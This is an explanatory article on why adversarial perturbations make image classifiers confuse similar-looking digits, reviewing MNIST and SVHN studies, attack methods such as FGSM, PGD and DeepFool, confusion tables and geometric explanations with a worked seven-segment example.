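# Why adversarial perturbations make digit classifiers confuse similar-looking digits

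## How a digit classifier decides, and how a perturbation changes its answer

A digit classifier is a program that labels an image of a single digit as one of the digits from 0 to 9. Modern classifiers rarely mislabel ordinary images, but anyone who can inspect a classifier's workings can usually find a small change to an image that makes the classifier mislabel it, while people still read it correctly. Researchers call such a change an adversarial perturbation. The source digit is the one the image shows, and the target digit is the wrong one the classifier gives.

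When a perturbation makes a classifier misread a digit, some wrong answers are more common than others. In *Understanding and Diagnosing Vulnerability under Adversarial Attacks*, Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2020) perturbed handwritten digits without aiming for any particular wrong answer. More than half of the misread 4s were classified as 9s, and almost none as 0s. A 4 and a 9 look alike, as do several of the other commonly confused pairs, which suggests that the errors are related to shape, though researchers disagree about how.

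### The images

Most of the experiments use MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. LeCun, Cortes and Burges assembled it from the writing of US Census Bureau employees and high-school students, with no writer contributing to both the training and test sets (*The MNIST Database*). Each image is a grid of 28 by 28 greyscale pixels with a label from 0 to 9. They scaled every digit to fit a box of 20 by 20 pixels and centred it by its centre of mass, so the stem of one 4 tends to lie near the stem of another. Attack papers usually rescale the pixel values to run from 0 (blank) to 1 (full ink).

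House numbers are harder to classify. *Reading Digits in Natural Images with Unsupervised Feature Learning*, by Netzer, Wang and colleagues, introduced the Street View House Numbers set (SVHN), which contains digits cropped from Google's street-level photographs and resized to 32 by 32 pixels. It has 73,257 training digits, 26,032 test digits and 531,131 additional, easier digits. Most come from printed signs, but their fonts, colours, lighting and blur vary widely. The paper puts human accuracy at 98.0%.

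In the German road-sign benchmark GTSRB, each label stands for a whole sign rather than a digit. *Man vs. Computer* (Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues, 2012) describes the set, which holds 51,840 photographs in 43 classes. The class list in *Red Light, Green Light Teaching AI to Read Traffic Signs* (Johns, 2025) includes eight speed limits: 20, 30, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 and 120 km/h. A classifier trained on these labels has a score for "speed limit 30" but none for the digit 3. If it reports 80 for a 30 sign, it has confused two signs that happen to differ in one digit, without necessarily comparing a 3 with an 8. It can never report 40, because the set has no such class.

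### One image of a 4, from pixels to answer

Most of these classifiers are convolutional networks, which pass small filters over an image and combine the results. The University of Toronto's teaching notebook *Adversarial Examples* contains a network small enough to follow by hand.

The 4 enters as 784 numbers, one per pixel. The first layer slides five filters over the image. Each filter is a 5 by 5 grid of weights, and at every position the network multiplies the weights by the pixels beneath them and adds the products. A filter that responds to vertical edges would give large sums along the stem of the 4. The network learns the weights during training, which adjusts them until its answers are correct. The network then sets negative sums to zero and keeps only the largest value in each 2 by 2 block, which leaves five maps of 14 by 14. A second layer applies ten filters across those five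 maps and shrinks the results in the same way, to ten maps of 7 by 7. The next layer turns these 490 numbers into 32 weighted sums, again with negatives set to zero, and these 32 numbers are the network's final internal representation of the image.

The last layer computes ten scores, called logits, one for each digit. Each logit is a weighted sum of the same 32 numbers plus a constant, and the weights for one digit form its class vector. The digit with the highest logit is the answer. Networks in published experiments follow the same plan on a larger scale. The MNIST network in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) has 32 and then 64 filters, followed by a layer of 1,024 units.

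Suppose our image gives the digit 4 a logit of 8.0, the digit 9 a logit of 5.0, the digit 7 a logit of 1.0 and the other seven digits −1.0 each. To get probabilities, the network raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total. This gives the 4 a probability of about 95% and the 9 just under 5%. Training reduces the loss, a number that is large when the right label has a low probability. The loss is usually the negative logarithm of that probability.

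Gradually darkening and lightening pixels changes the logits gradually too, and at some point the logit for 9 may equal the logit for 4. The images where two digits tie for the highest logit form the decision boundary between those digits. A perturbation succeeds when it moves the image across a boundary, and the target digit is the one with the highest logit on the other side.

### Attacks and their budgets

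An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack aims for a specific one. For example, the Toronto notebook starts with an image of a 5 and adjusts added noise until the network classifies it as a 3. Bowdoin College's *Adversarial images*, a homework exercise in turning 4s into 9s, defines an adversarial perturbation as any addition to the image that changes the assigned class. Taken literally, that definition would include erasing the 4 and drawing a 9. Attacks therefore need a limit on the change, called a perturbation budget, and researchers measure the size of the change in three main ways.

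- **L-infinity** limits the largest change to any single pixel. Every pixel may move, but none by much.
- **L2** limits the overall Euclidean size: square the change at each pixel, add up the squares, take the root.
- **L0** limits how many pixels change, and each of those may go from blank to full ink.

A common L-infinity budget on MNIST is 0.3 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. That is not tiny, but people can still read the digits because MNIST pixels are nearly all ink or no ink. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used this point to justify their budget of 0.25 in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Above 0.5, the budget no longer keeps digits readable, as Mądry and colleagues note, because the attacker can turn any image into the same uniform grey. They also found that an L2 budget of 4.5 allows changes big enough to confuse a person. A budget therefore only approximates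 the condition that people still read the digit correctly, and one that is too large can allow images that people can't read correctly.

Much of the evidence comes from three attacks. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, calculates whether more or less ink at each pixel would raise the loss, then shifts all pixels at once in the directions that raise it, each by the full L-infinity budget. It is quick, and *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) notes that it was designed for speed rather than to find the smallest possible change.

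A perturbation can change a classifier's answer because many small changes add up. In a weighted sum over n pixels whose weights have average size m, moving every pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the sum by ε × m × n. With 784 pixels and ε at 0.25, the shift is 196 times the average weight size. Goodfellow and colleagues showed the effect on a very simple classifier that only distinguished 3s from 7s. The perturbation raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%, though the added pattern did not look related to 3s or 7s to people.

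Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps of the same kind and pulls the image back inside the budget whenever a step leaves it. One step is

x(t+1) = Π [ x(t) + α · sign( ∇L( x(t), y ) ) ]

where x(t) is the image after t steps, y the source digit, L the loss, ∇L the list of its rates of change with respect to each pixel, α the step size and Π the operation that returns the image to the allowed range. Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of 0.01 on MNIST with a budget of 0.3, starting from a random point within the budget.

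The Jacobian saliency map attack (JSMA) tries to make the classifier output a chosen wrong digit while changing few pixels (a small L0 distance). Each round, it calculates how every pixel affects all ten outputs, then changes the two pixels that together do most to raise the target digit's output while lowering the others. In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) reached the chosen target 97.1% of the time and changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, or about 32 of 784.

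Untargeted PGD uses only the source digit's label. It is designed to lower that digit's score relative to the rest, without specifying which digit should replace it. However, the loss favors wrong digits that already have high probability, because its rate of change with respect to a wrong digit's logit equals that digit's current probability. The upward pressure therefore goes mainly to the runner-up. In the invented example above, the 9 holds about 97% of the probability on wrong digits and gets the same share of the pressure. Another digit can still end up with the highest score, because each pixel change affects all ten logits at once and the probabilities shift from step to step.

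*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) describes a targeted version of FGSM, in which the attacker puts the target digit's label in the formula and changes the image in the direction that lowers the loss for that label. Because the attacker chooses the target, the target isn't evidence of the network's tendencies. It can be informative to measure how large a change each target needs, or how often the attack fails under a fixed limit on the size of the change.

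### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, the developer repeatedly perturbs images to fool the current network, keeps their correct labels, and adjusts the weights to lower the loss on them. The network must learn boundaries that not only separate ordinary images but also stay clear of every allowed perturbation of each image. These boundaries are harder to learn, and Mądry and colleagues found that very small networks trained this way output the same digit for every image. With enough capacity, the gain is large. Their standard MNIST network classified 99.2% of ordinary test images correctly but only 6.4% of FGSM images, while their adversarially trained network classified 98.8% of ordinary images correctly and 89.3% under the strongest PGD attack they tried. Training on FGSM images alone did not give the same protection at large budgets, because the network learned to handle that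 narrow set of perturbations and remained vulnerable to PGD. Even with PGD training, accuracy fell sharply soon after the attack exceeded the training budget of 0.3. *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (2018), which tested L0, L2 and L-infinity attacks, judged the problem far from solved even with this defence.

### What "visually similar" can mean

To say that a target digit resembles the source digit is to make one of at least three claims, and they can disagree.

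Saying that two digits look similar may be a claim about people's judgements. Researchers can test such a claim by asking people to rate pairs of digits, or by counting the mistakes people make on images that are hard to read. Stallkamp and colleagues counted people's mistakes on road signs. Speed-limit signs, which differ only in the number, caused more than 70% of the errors made by their best human reader. Low resolution was the main difficulty.

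Pixel distance can be measured without human judgments, by subtracting one image from another and taking the L2 size of the difference. It uses the same measure as an L2 budget, but it captures shape poorly, because a thin stroke moved two pixels sideways may no longer overlap its old position. Results that LeCun and colleagues list for nearest-neighbour classifiers, which label a digit by the training images closest to it, suggest how much this matters. With plain Euclidean distance between unprocessed images, two separate tests had error rates of 5.0% and 3.09%. Straightening, cleaning and blurring the images, allowing shifts of up to two pixels and using a slightly different distance reduced the rate to 1.22%. A method that compared outlines instead had an error rate of 0.63%. Some digits are therefore closest in pixel distance to a different digit, even though their shape identifies them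 correctly.

Digits can be compared by the strokes they share. A 4 with a closed top and a 9 both have a loop with a stem down the right side, and a 3 becomes an 8 if its left side closes. Thickness and position don't affect this comparison, but it depends on how one divides a digit into parts and on the handwriting, since many people leave the top of a 4 open. It can also give a very different result from pixel distance. A 6 and a 9 are similar in their parts because each is a loop with a tail, but they may be far apart in pixel distance because much of their ink lies in different places.

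A fair test of whether similarity explains a classifier's errors ranks pairs of digits by similarity before looking at those errors. The ranking could use people's ratings, pixel distance or a fixed list of strokes. Zheng and colleagues instead ran their untargeted attack, tabulated which digits the classifier reported, and then suggested that a perturbation can more easily turn an image into a "similar" one by moving and reusing its pixels. About two in five of their misread 7s came out as 3s, and they describe the 3 as a curved version of the 7. That may be correct, but almost any two digits share some feature. If most of the 7s had come out as 1s, the straight stem would have explained the result equally well, as would the horizontal bar if they had come out as 2s. Calling a pair similar because the classifier confused it, and then explaining the confusion by the similarity, is circular.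 Under many rankings made in advance, a 7 reported as a 3 would count as evidence against the resemblance account.

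## How often the wrong answer is a similar digit

The most detailed evidence is a table from Zheng and colleagues that breaks down their classifier's errors on perturbed images by the digit it predicted. They trained the classifier, which had four convolutional layers and three further layers, only on ordinary MNIST images. They attacked it with untargeted PGD, using 40 steps and an L-infinity budget of 0.3. The shares for each source digit add up to about 100%, so each of the nine possible wrong digits would receive about 11% if the errors were spread evenly.

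| Source digit | Commonest target | Second commonest target |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 (39.3%) | 2 (22.8%) |
| 1 | 7 (33.0%) | 4 (23.7%) |
| 2 | 7 (26.0%) | 3 (25.0%) |
| 3 | 5 (77.0%) | 7 (8.4%) |
| 4 | 9 (53.5%) | 8 (10.5%) |
| 5 | 9 (39.1%) | 3 (38.6%) |
| 6 | 5 (65.8%) | 0 (13.8%) |
| 7 | 3 (39.3%) | 9 (22.5%) |
| 8 | 3 (38.0%) | 5 (24.1%) |
| 9 | 4 (47.5%) | 8 (19.2%) |

A digit's most common wrong answer accounts for 46% of its misread images on average, about four times the 11% expected if errors were spread evenly. The top two account for 67%, against an even share of 22%. The pattern varies by digit. The classifier reported 5 for 77% of misread 3s, but for misread 2s it reported 7, 3 and 1 almost equally often (26.0%, 25.0% and 21.8%). For misread 5s, it reported 9 more often than 3 by only half a percentage point. A slightly different network could easily reverse the order of results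 this close.

An earlier paper, *Robustness to Adversarial Examples through an Ensemble of Specialists* (2017), found a similar concentration of errors with FGSM. Its method keeps the most common targets for each class until they cover at least 80% of the errors. Applied to the table from Zheng and colleagues, this method keeps only two to four targets per digit. It would keep eight if the errors were spread evenly.

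Some of this concentration may arise because the classifier gives certain wrong answers more often, whatever the source digit. If every source digit counts equally, 5 receives 20% of all the wrong answers and 0 receives 2%, compared with 10% each if they were spread evenly. A classifier that tends to answer 5 under attack will confuse several digits with 5, whether or not they look like a 5.

### Which of these pairs look alike

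Judged by eye, six or seven of the ten most common targets look like the original digit. Most people would probably agree that a 4 and a 9 resemble each other, so errors in both directions count. It is also easy to see how a 1 could be read as a 7, an 8 as a 3, or a 6 as a 5, and a 3 and a 5 share most of their lower half. A 0 and a 6 are a weaker match. Few people would pick 7 as the digit most like a 2, 9 as most like a 5, or 3 as most like a 7. Judging similarity after seeing the results may bias this count.

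A classifier that uses only outlines gives a more independent check on which digits look alike. *Few-Shot Learning of a Graph-Based Neural Network Model Without Backpropagation* (2025) describes one that reduces each digit to a graph of start points, corners and end points, then compares the graphs. On ordinary images of six of the digits, its main errors were reading 2s as 3s (152 images) and 7s as 1s (118). The PGD results agree on the 2s, for which 3 was a close second among the wrong answers. But only 12.5% of the 7s misread under PGD were read as 1s, fewer than were read as 3s, 9s or 2s.

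Closeness in value is easier to test than similarity in shape, because it needs no judgement about shape. The PGD table shows no tendency to confuse digits that are close in value. A classifier that treated digits as quantities might show one, for example by confusing a 3 with a 4 more often than with an 8. Across the 18 combinations where source and target differ by one, the target receives 10.7% of the misread images on average, almost exactly the even share. The classifier never reported 7 for a misread 6, or 6 for a misread 7, and it reported 4 for 0.0% of misread 3s. The large exception is 6s read as 5s, but those two digits also have similar shapes.

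Photographs of objects do not allow such a clean test. ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 categories, includes 117 breeds of dog. When a perturbation makes a network mistake one breed for another, the wrong answer resembles the right one in both appearance and meaning. Mopuri, Shaj and Babu (2020) tried to separate appearance from meaning in *Adversarial Fooling Beyond "Flipping the Label"*. They measured similarity of meaning with WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning, and visual similarity by the angle between two categories' class vectors.

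The two measures usually agreed for a network's top-ranked labels, but not always. One network confused brain coral with jackfruit, which have little in common except a bumpy surface. Their visual similarity was 0.23, while 95% of all pairs scored below 0.1. The network also confused mixing bowls with eggnog, because photographs of eggnog nearly always show a bowl. MNIST digits have no surroundings and no relevant meaning beyond their value, so similarity between them comes mostly from the arrangement of ink. Class vectors are an imperfect measure of visual similarity because they record what the network has learned to treat as alike, which may not match what people see.

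Errors also concentrate on a few labels outside digit classification. Ozbulak (2021), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, examined perturbed images that fooled a network other than the one used to make them. In 71% of cases, the wrong label was among the five that the network had ranked highest for the unperturbed image.

### Other networks and other attacks

One table from one network can't show which pairs are typical. Catak, Sivaslioglu and Sahinbas (2020), in *A Generative Model based Adversarial Security of Deep Learning and Linear Classifier*, provide comparable tables for two more MNIST networks without adversarial training. Their strongest attack was the basic iterative method (BIM), which repeats FGSM in small steps and closely resembles PGD. The axis labels in their tables are swapped, since the totals match the number of test images of each digit only if the columns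 are the source digits. With the labels corrected, these are the most common wrong answers, as shares of the misread images:

| Source digit | Earlier network, PGD | First new network, BIM | Second new network, BIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 (29%) | 2 (39%) |
| 1 | 7 | 4 (47%) | 8 (33%) |
| 2 | 7 | 3 (35%) | 3 (39%) |
| 3 | 5 | 5 (34%) | 5 (33%) |
| 4 | 9 | 9 (52%) | 9 (45%) |
| 5 | 9 | 3 (40%) | 3 (39%) |
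| 6 | 5 | 4 (41%) | 2 (26%) |
| 7 | 3 | 3 (49%) | 9 (33%) |
| 8 | 3 | 2 (27%) | 2 (52%) |
| 9 | 4 | 4 (30%) | 7 (40%) |

Errors are also concentrated in the new networks, where a digit's most common wrong answer accounts for an average of 38% of its errors in each network. Which wrong answer is most common varies much more between networks. Only 3s and 4s have the same one in all three, with 3s most often misclassified as 5s and 4s as 9s. In the new networks, 2s and 5s are both misclassified mainly as 3s, which was a close second for both in the earlier network. For 1s and 6s, the most common wrong answer is different in each network.

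Catak and colleagues also ran single-step FGSM on both networks. FGSM and BIM produced the same most common wrong answer for nine of the ten digits in the first network and eight in the second. Under BIM, the two networks had the same most common wrong answer for only five digits. Retraining or redesigning the network therefore changes the most common wrong answers more than switching between these two attacks, which both follow the same kind of gradient. In a much simpler classifier, with a single layer of weights, 4s often became 9s (49%), as in the earlier results, but 58% of misread 3s became 8s.

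Which wrong answer a network gives can depend on the attack. Mopuri and colleagues compared several attacks on ImageNet. DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that reaches a decision boundary, nearly always swapped the network's first and second choices, and in 10,000 images it never pushed the correct label below third place. PGD pushed the correct label much further down the ranking. Universal perturbations, which use one fixed pattern for every image, drove the answers towards a small set of categories. For one network, the answers for 50,000 images covered only 17% of the categories. A table of digit errors made with a universal perturbation might therefore reflect the perturbation more than the similarity between digits.

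*Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms* (Nesmachnow and Toutouh, 2025) reports the newest measurement on digits. Nesmachnow and Toutouh generated new images rather than perturbing existing ones. They used a generator, a network that turns a list of 100 random numbers into an image of a requested digit, and searched for lists whose images the classifier misread. When they requested a 3 and the classifier assigned more than 90% probability to a wrong digit, that digit was 9 in over 70% of cases. In contrast, Zheng and colleagues found that under PGD only 3% of misread 3s were classified as 9.

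The two experiments overlap in that the usual target for a 3 was still common. Among all the misread 3s from the more productive of the two searches, 59% were classified as 9s and 34% as 5s. However, a generator can alter the slant, thickness and curve of the handwriting, so the results show which unusual 3s the classifier misreads rather than how it misreads an ordinary 3 after a small perturbation. Nesmachnow and Toutouh state that people could read all the images correctly, but they describe no test with human readers.

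### Ordinary mistakes and damaged images

If attacks simply exaggerate a classifier's existing weaknesses, the same pairs should also be confused without an attack. The first network from Catak and colleagues misread 186 of the 10,000 unperturbed test images. Seven combinations occurred at least seven times each: 9s read as 4s or 7s, 6s as 0s or 4s, 2s as 7s, 7s as 2s, and 5s as 3s. Because these errors come from a different network and involve no attack, they can serve as a ranking made in advance. In the PGD table from Zheng and colleagues, each of these combinations accounts for an average of 24% of the misread images of its source digit, about twice what an even split among the nine wrong digits would give.

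Ordinary errors therefore predict adversarial ones to some extent, but not the strongest confusion. The same network read only one unperturbed 3 as a 5, but under BIM it read 342 of the 1,010 test 3s as 5s. Some of this difference may be chance, because the network made only six errors on unperturbed 3s. Even so, a confusion that is very rare in normal use can become common under attack.

Sikar, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues (2024), in *The Misclassification Likelihood Matrix*, applied 12 kinds of damage not designed to fool a classifier, including blur, noise, fog and pixelation, to the MNIST test images at ten strengths. Their network's average accuracy fell from 97.6% at the mildest level to 48.8% at the strongest. A 7 read as a 2 was a prominent error on both clean and damaged images. A 9 read as a 7 was the most common error on clean images but did not stand out on damaged ones. Under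 PGD, by comparison, each of these errors was only the third most common result for its source digit.

The comparison is rough because the matrix scores each pair of digits from a single damaged image instead of counting errors. It uses the image whose ten output probabilities came closest to the network's typical output for the wrong digit, so one odd image can change a pair's score. Sikar and colleagues did count errors on clean images. There, the network misread 3s mostly as 5 and 7, which were also the top two targets under PGD. It misread 8s as 0, 6 and 9, but not as 3, the top target for 8s under PGD.

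A change of dataset can produce confusions that have little to do with resemblance. *An In-Depth Analysis of Adversarial Discriminative Domain Adaptation for Digit Classification* (2024) tested classifiers on digits from a different source than their labelled training images, for example on house numbers when the labelled images were handwritten. The classifiers often read 7s as 1s, which the paper attributes to the similar structure of the two digits. But they also often read 0s and 4s as 1s. The paper says accuracy on 1s was high probably because the classifiers answered 1 too often, whatever the image showed. That bias would also explain at least some of the 7s read as 1s.

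Recent work on handwritten letters shows a steadier pattern. In *A Sobel-Gradient MLP Baseline for Handwritten Character Recognition* (2025), I and L were confused most often, with 187 errors in one direction and 221 in the other. G and Q were also often confused. The same two pairs produced the most errors in *Confusion-Adaptive Margin Learning for Handwritten Letter Recognition* (2026), which then added a training penalty to push the network's representations of such pairs apart. With the penalty, I/L errors fell only from 344 to 334, and G/Q errors rose from 137 to 145. This may be because some of these letters are ambiguous as written.

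### Classifiers trained to resist attacks

Adversarial training removes most of the errors on MNIST, so any resemblance between the digits that are still confused is informative. In *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training*, Tian, Kuang and colleagues (2021) adversarially trained classifiers on six datasets, including MNIST, SVHN and ImageNet, and attacked them with PGD. The confusion tables were roughly symmetrical, meaning that a classifier that often mistook one class for another usually made the reverse mistake as well. The errors of the standard network discussed above were less symmetrical. It read 66% of the 6s it got wrong as 5s, but only 12% of the 5s it got wrong as 6s.

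On SVHN, the adversarially trained classifier often swapped 6 and 8. The two differ mainly in whether the upper part closes, and in small, blurred house numbers the opening in the 6 may be only a few pixels wide. The perturbation budget was 0.031, about a tenth of the usual one for MNIST. Tian and colleagues describe the commonly confused pairs as similar in shape or type, but they judged this from the confusion tables and did not rank the pairs by similarity beforehand.

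Tian and colleagues also tested whether an error depends on one particular wrong category being available. They used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, where an attack made the classifier label 200 cats as dogs. They removed all dogs from the training images and retrained. The new classifier labelled 119 of those 200 cats correctly under attack, so for those images, dog was the only wrong label the attack could produce. They did not repeat the test on digits, where it could show, for example, how many 4s would still be misread if there were no 9s.

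Another of their experiments weakens the link with shape. They gave MNIST digits coloured backgrounds, with some digits sharing a colour, and trained a new classifier on perturbed versions. Under attack, it confused digits that shared a background. A 2 and a 3 on the same colour became a common confusion, while a 2 and a 5 on different colours did not. The colours had almost no effect on the accuracy of an ordinarily trained classifier. The budget was 0.5, so the attack could wipe out much of the digit as well as the background, but the digits had the same shapes as before and the confusions matched the colours. Plain MNIST digits may be confused by shape partly because their images contain little else for a classifier to use.

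## First explanation: similar digits lie across the nearest decision boundary

The geometric explanation treats each image as a point in a space with one dimension per pixel (784 for MNIST). The classifier divides that space into ten regions, one for each digit. An attacker who can change the image only slightly can reach only nearby regions. If 4s and 9s share most of their ink, their regions should lie side by side, and the shortest way out of the 4 region should usually lead into the 9 region. This argument depends only on distances, so it would hold even if the network had learned nothing about loops or stems.

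### The distance from an image to a boundary

The argument is exact for a linear classifier, which has a single layer and computes each logit directly from the pixels:

z_c = w_c · x + b_c

Here x is the image, b_c is a constant, and w_c is the class vector for digit c, with one weight per pixel in this case. If the image shows the source digit s, the attacker must reduce the logit gap z_s − z_t to zero to reach the boundary with a target digit t.

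Adding a perturbation r to the image changes that gap by (w_s − w_t) · r. For a fixed L2 size, r closes the gap fastest when it points in the direction of w_t − w_s. Each unit of movement then removes ‖w_s − w_t‖₂, the Euclidean length of the difference between the two class vectors. The distance is therefore

L2 distance = (z_s − z_t) / ‖w_s − w_t‖₂

Under an L-infinity budget of ε, the best plan is to move every pixel by ε in whichever direction favours t. This closes the gap by ε times the sum of the absolute differences between the weights, known as the L1 norm:

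L-infinity distance = (z_s − z_t) / ‖w_s − w_t‖₁

Both formulas omit the constraint that pixels stay between 0 and 1. The target with the smallest distance is the easiest wrong answer to produce. For other targets, the distance is only a lower bound on the perturbation needed, because a third digit may have the highest logit where s and t tie.

Similar digits tend to have a small gap between their logits, since an image of a 4 contains much of the ink that raises the logit for 9. But their class vectors also tend to be similar, and dividing the gap by a small difference between the vectors puts the boundary further away. When two class vectors nearly coincide, almost any perturbation raises or lowers both logits together. The invented image of a 4 from earlier has logits of 8.0 for the 4, 5.0 for the 9 and 1.0 for the 7. If the difference between the class vectors for 4 and 9 has length 1,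 the boundary with 9 is 3.0 away. If the difference for 4 and 7 has length 3.5, the boundary with 7 is only 2.0 away, even though the classifier gave the 7 almost no probability. A more similar digit therefore has a nearer boundary only if the gap between the logits shrinks by a larger factor than the difference between the class vectors.

The same L2 distance also matters for random noise. In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) trained networks to tell apart pairs of CIFAR-10 categories and found that random perturbations ten times the size of a successful attack mostly failed to change the answer. Random noise spreads over all directions, so in a 784-pixel image only about 1/28 of its length typically points towards any given boundary. But if the boundaries are flat and the noise is equally strong in every direction,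 it still crosses the nearest boundary most often. The geometric account therefore predicts that such noise and L2 attacks should produce similar confusions. The damaged images that Sikar and colleagues tested only partly matched the PGD results, but most of their damage, such as blur and fog, was not noise of this kind.

### DeepFool and the curved boundaries of deep networks

The boundaries of a deep network curve, so the formulas no longer give exact distances. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) handles this by repeatedly replacing the network with a linear approximation. At the current image, the method calculates how each logit changes with each pixel and uses these rates of change in place of the class vectors. It then applies the distance formula to all nine wrong digits, selects the one with the nearest boundary, and moves the image just far enough to reach that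 boundary if the network were linear. If the network's answer has not changed, the method repeats the calculation from the new image, where a different digit may be nearest. At the end, it enlarges the total perturbation by 2% to push the image over the boundary.

This usually took fewer than three rounds. The method doesn't guarantee the smallest possible perturbation, because each round uses only the current approximation. On MNIST, though, it found much smaller perturbations than FGSM did. For a convolutional network, the perturbation's L2 norm averaged 20% of the image's, compared with 100% for FGSM.

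DeepFool has no targeted version, according to the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016). The wrong digit it produces is therefore evidence of which boundary is nearest, and a confusion table made with DeepFool would test the geometric account more directly than one made with PGD. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues report the sizes of their perturbations but no confusion table. The one digit they illustrate is a 1 misclassified as a 7, which was also the most common error for 1s in Zheng and colleagues' table.

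PGD's large perturbation budget makes it harder to tell from PGD tables which boundaries are nearest. The L-infinity version of DeepFool needed an average change of only about 0.10 per pixel to fool the convolutional MNIST network, and 0.04 for a network without convolutions. Zheng and colleagues allowed 0.3. If their network was about as fragile, the attack could have moved many images well past the nearest boundary and into another region.

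The classifier may still tend to keep predicting the first wrong digit, because PGD favours whichever wrong digit is already most probable. Goodfellow and colleagues tracked the ten logits for one image of a 4 as they scaled up an FGSM perturbation. The logits changed along nearly straight segments, and the wrong answers stayed the same over a wide range of perturbation sizes.

An attack that follows the loss can also move in a direction that misses the nearest boundary, and it may cross a different one. *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (2019) searched directly for the closest boundary point. For one image, that point was 0.178 away, while an attack that followed the loss ended up 0.494 away.

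Distances inside the network are easier to calculate because the last layer is linear. *Decision boundaries and convex hulls in the feature space* (2022) could therefore compute an image's exact distance to the boundary with each other class in the network's internal representation. But an attacker changes pixels, and reaching two boundaries at the same internal distance may require very different changes to the image.

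### How much nearer the nearest boundary is

If all nine boundaries were almost equally close, small random differences in training could decide which was nearest. That would fit the earlier finding that the most common wrong answer often changes from one network to another. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) compared targeted and untargeted attacks on the same images at several resolutions. Forcing a chosen wrong answer required only a modestly larger L2 change than causing any wrong answer, and the difference shrank as the number of pixels rose. MNIST images are small, so if digits follow the same trend, the nearest boundary should have a bigger advantage on MNIST than on large photographs.

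Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, searched for the decision boundaries around 100 CIFAR-10 photographs. For each photograph, they found the closest boundary, then the closest in a direction at right angles to the first, and so on for up to 50 directions. The distance grew slowly, so each photograph had a boundary close by in many directions, and the category on the other side often differed from one direction to another. An attack that starts in a slightly different direction could therefore end in a different category with only a slightly larger perturbation.

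### A worked example with seven bars

A calculator display draws each digit by lighting some of seven bars. An invented classifier for these digits, with no training behind it, makes it possible to calculate every distance by hand. Each bar has the value 1 when lit and 0 when dark, so an image is a list of seven numbers. The template p_c is the correct pattern for digit c, and the logits are

z_c = p_c · x − ‖p_c‖² / 2

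The first term counts the lit bars that the image shares with the template. The second subtracts half the number of bars in the template. Without it, no other digit could score higher than the 8, which uses all seven bars. With these logits, the classifier always chooses the template closest to the image in L2 distance.

For a perfect copy of the source digit, the logit of a target that differs from it in d bars is d/2 lower than the source's. The two class vectors are the templates, which differ by 1 in d places, so their difference has an L2 norm of √d and an L1 norm of d. Dividing the logit gap by these norms gives an L2 distance to the boundary of √d/2 and an L-infinity distance of 1/2 for every d.

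Adding the upper-left bar to a 3 makes it a 9, and adding both left-hand bars makes it an 8. Turning it into a 4 requires adding the upper-left bar and removing the top and bottom ones.

| Target, from a 3 | Bars that differ | Logit gap | L2 distance | L-infinity distance | Target's lead at budget 0.4 | Target's lead at budget 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.1 | +0.1 |
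| 8 | 2 | 1.0 | 0.71 | 0.50 | −0.2 | +0.2 |
| 4 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.87 | 0.50 | −0.3 | +0.3 |

Under an L2 budget, the more similar digit is easier to reach because the logit gap shrinks faster than the difference between its class vector and the source's. Under an L-infinity budget, both shrink at the same rate, so the advantage disappears. Reaching the 4 requires changing three bars instead of one, but under an L-infinity budget the attacker can change all three without using more of the budget.

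The last two columns show the results when the attacker aims at each target with an L-infinity budget of e. The target's lead over the source is d(e − 1/2). This is negative when e is below 1/2, so every attack fails, and attacks aimed at similar digits come closest to succeeding. Once e exceeds 1/2, every attack succeeds, and dissimilar targets have the larger lead. At exactly 1/2, the attacker can set every bar to half brightness, which makes all ten digits tie. The resulting image is the uniform grey one that Mądry and colleagues warned about on MNIST.

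Under an L0 budget, an attack must change at least d/2 bars to reach the boundary, which again favours similar digits. The type of budget can therefore affect which errors appear, even for the same classifier.

Handwritten digits are less clear-cut than bars. If the templates contain shades of grey, the L-infinity distance is half the average difference between them, weighted towards larger differences. An L-infinity attack could then still favour a similar digit if the differences between the two templates are faint as well as few. For a classifier of this kind, L2 attacks should follow pixel similarity more closely than L-infinity attacks do. The tables from Zheng and colleagues and from Catak and colleagues can't be used to test this, because both groups used L-infinity attacks.

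The example also has two faults as a model of real networks. To make a 3 tie with a 9, the attacker has to light the missing bar to half brightness, which a person would notice, so the example can explain why one target is easier than another but not why tiny changes are enough. It also makes 9 the nearest digit to a 3, whereas Zheng and colleagues' network mostly mistook 3s for 5s and rarely for 9s. Handwritten digits are evidently at different distances from one another than calculator digits are.

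### Linearity

In the linearity account of Goodfellow and colleagues, small changes are enough because many of them add up in a weighted sum. That argument applies equally to every wrong digit. To explain why different networks often give the same wrong answer, they proposed that networks trained on the same data all resemble the linear classifier that the data would produce. If so, a deep network should output the same digit as this linear classifier.

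"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" tests this on MNIST by perturbing images to fool a deep network, then giving the same perturbed images to a linear classifier. When both were wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. A radial basis function network, which responds to an image's distance from stored points and is much less linear, agreed with the deep network in 54.3% of the cases where both were wrong.

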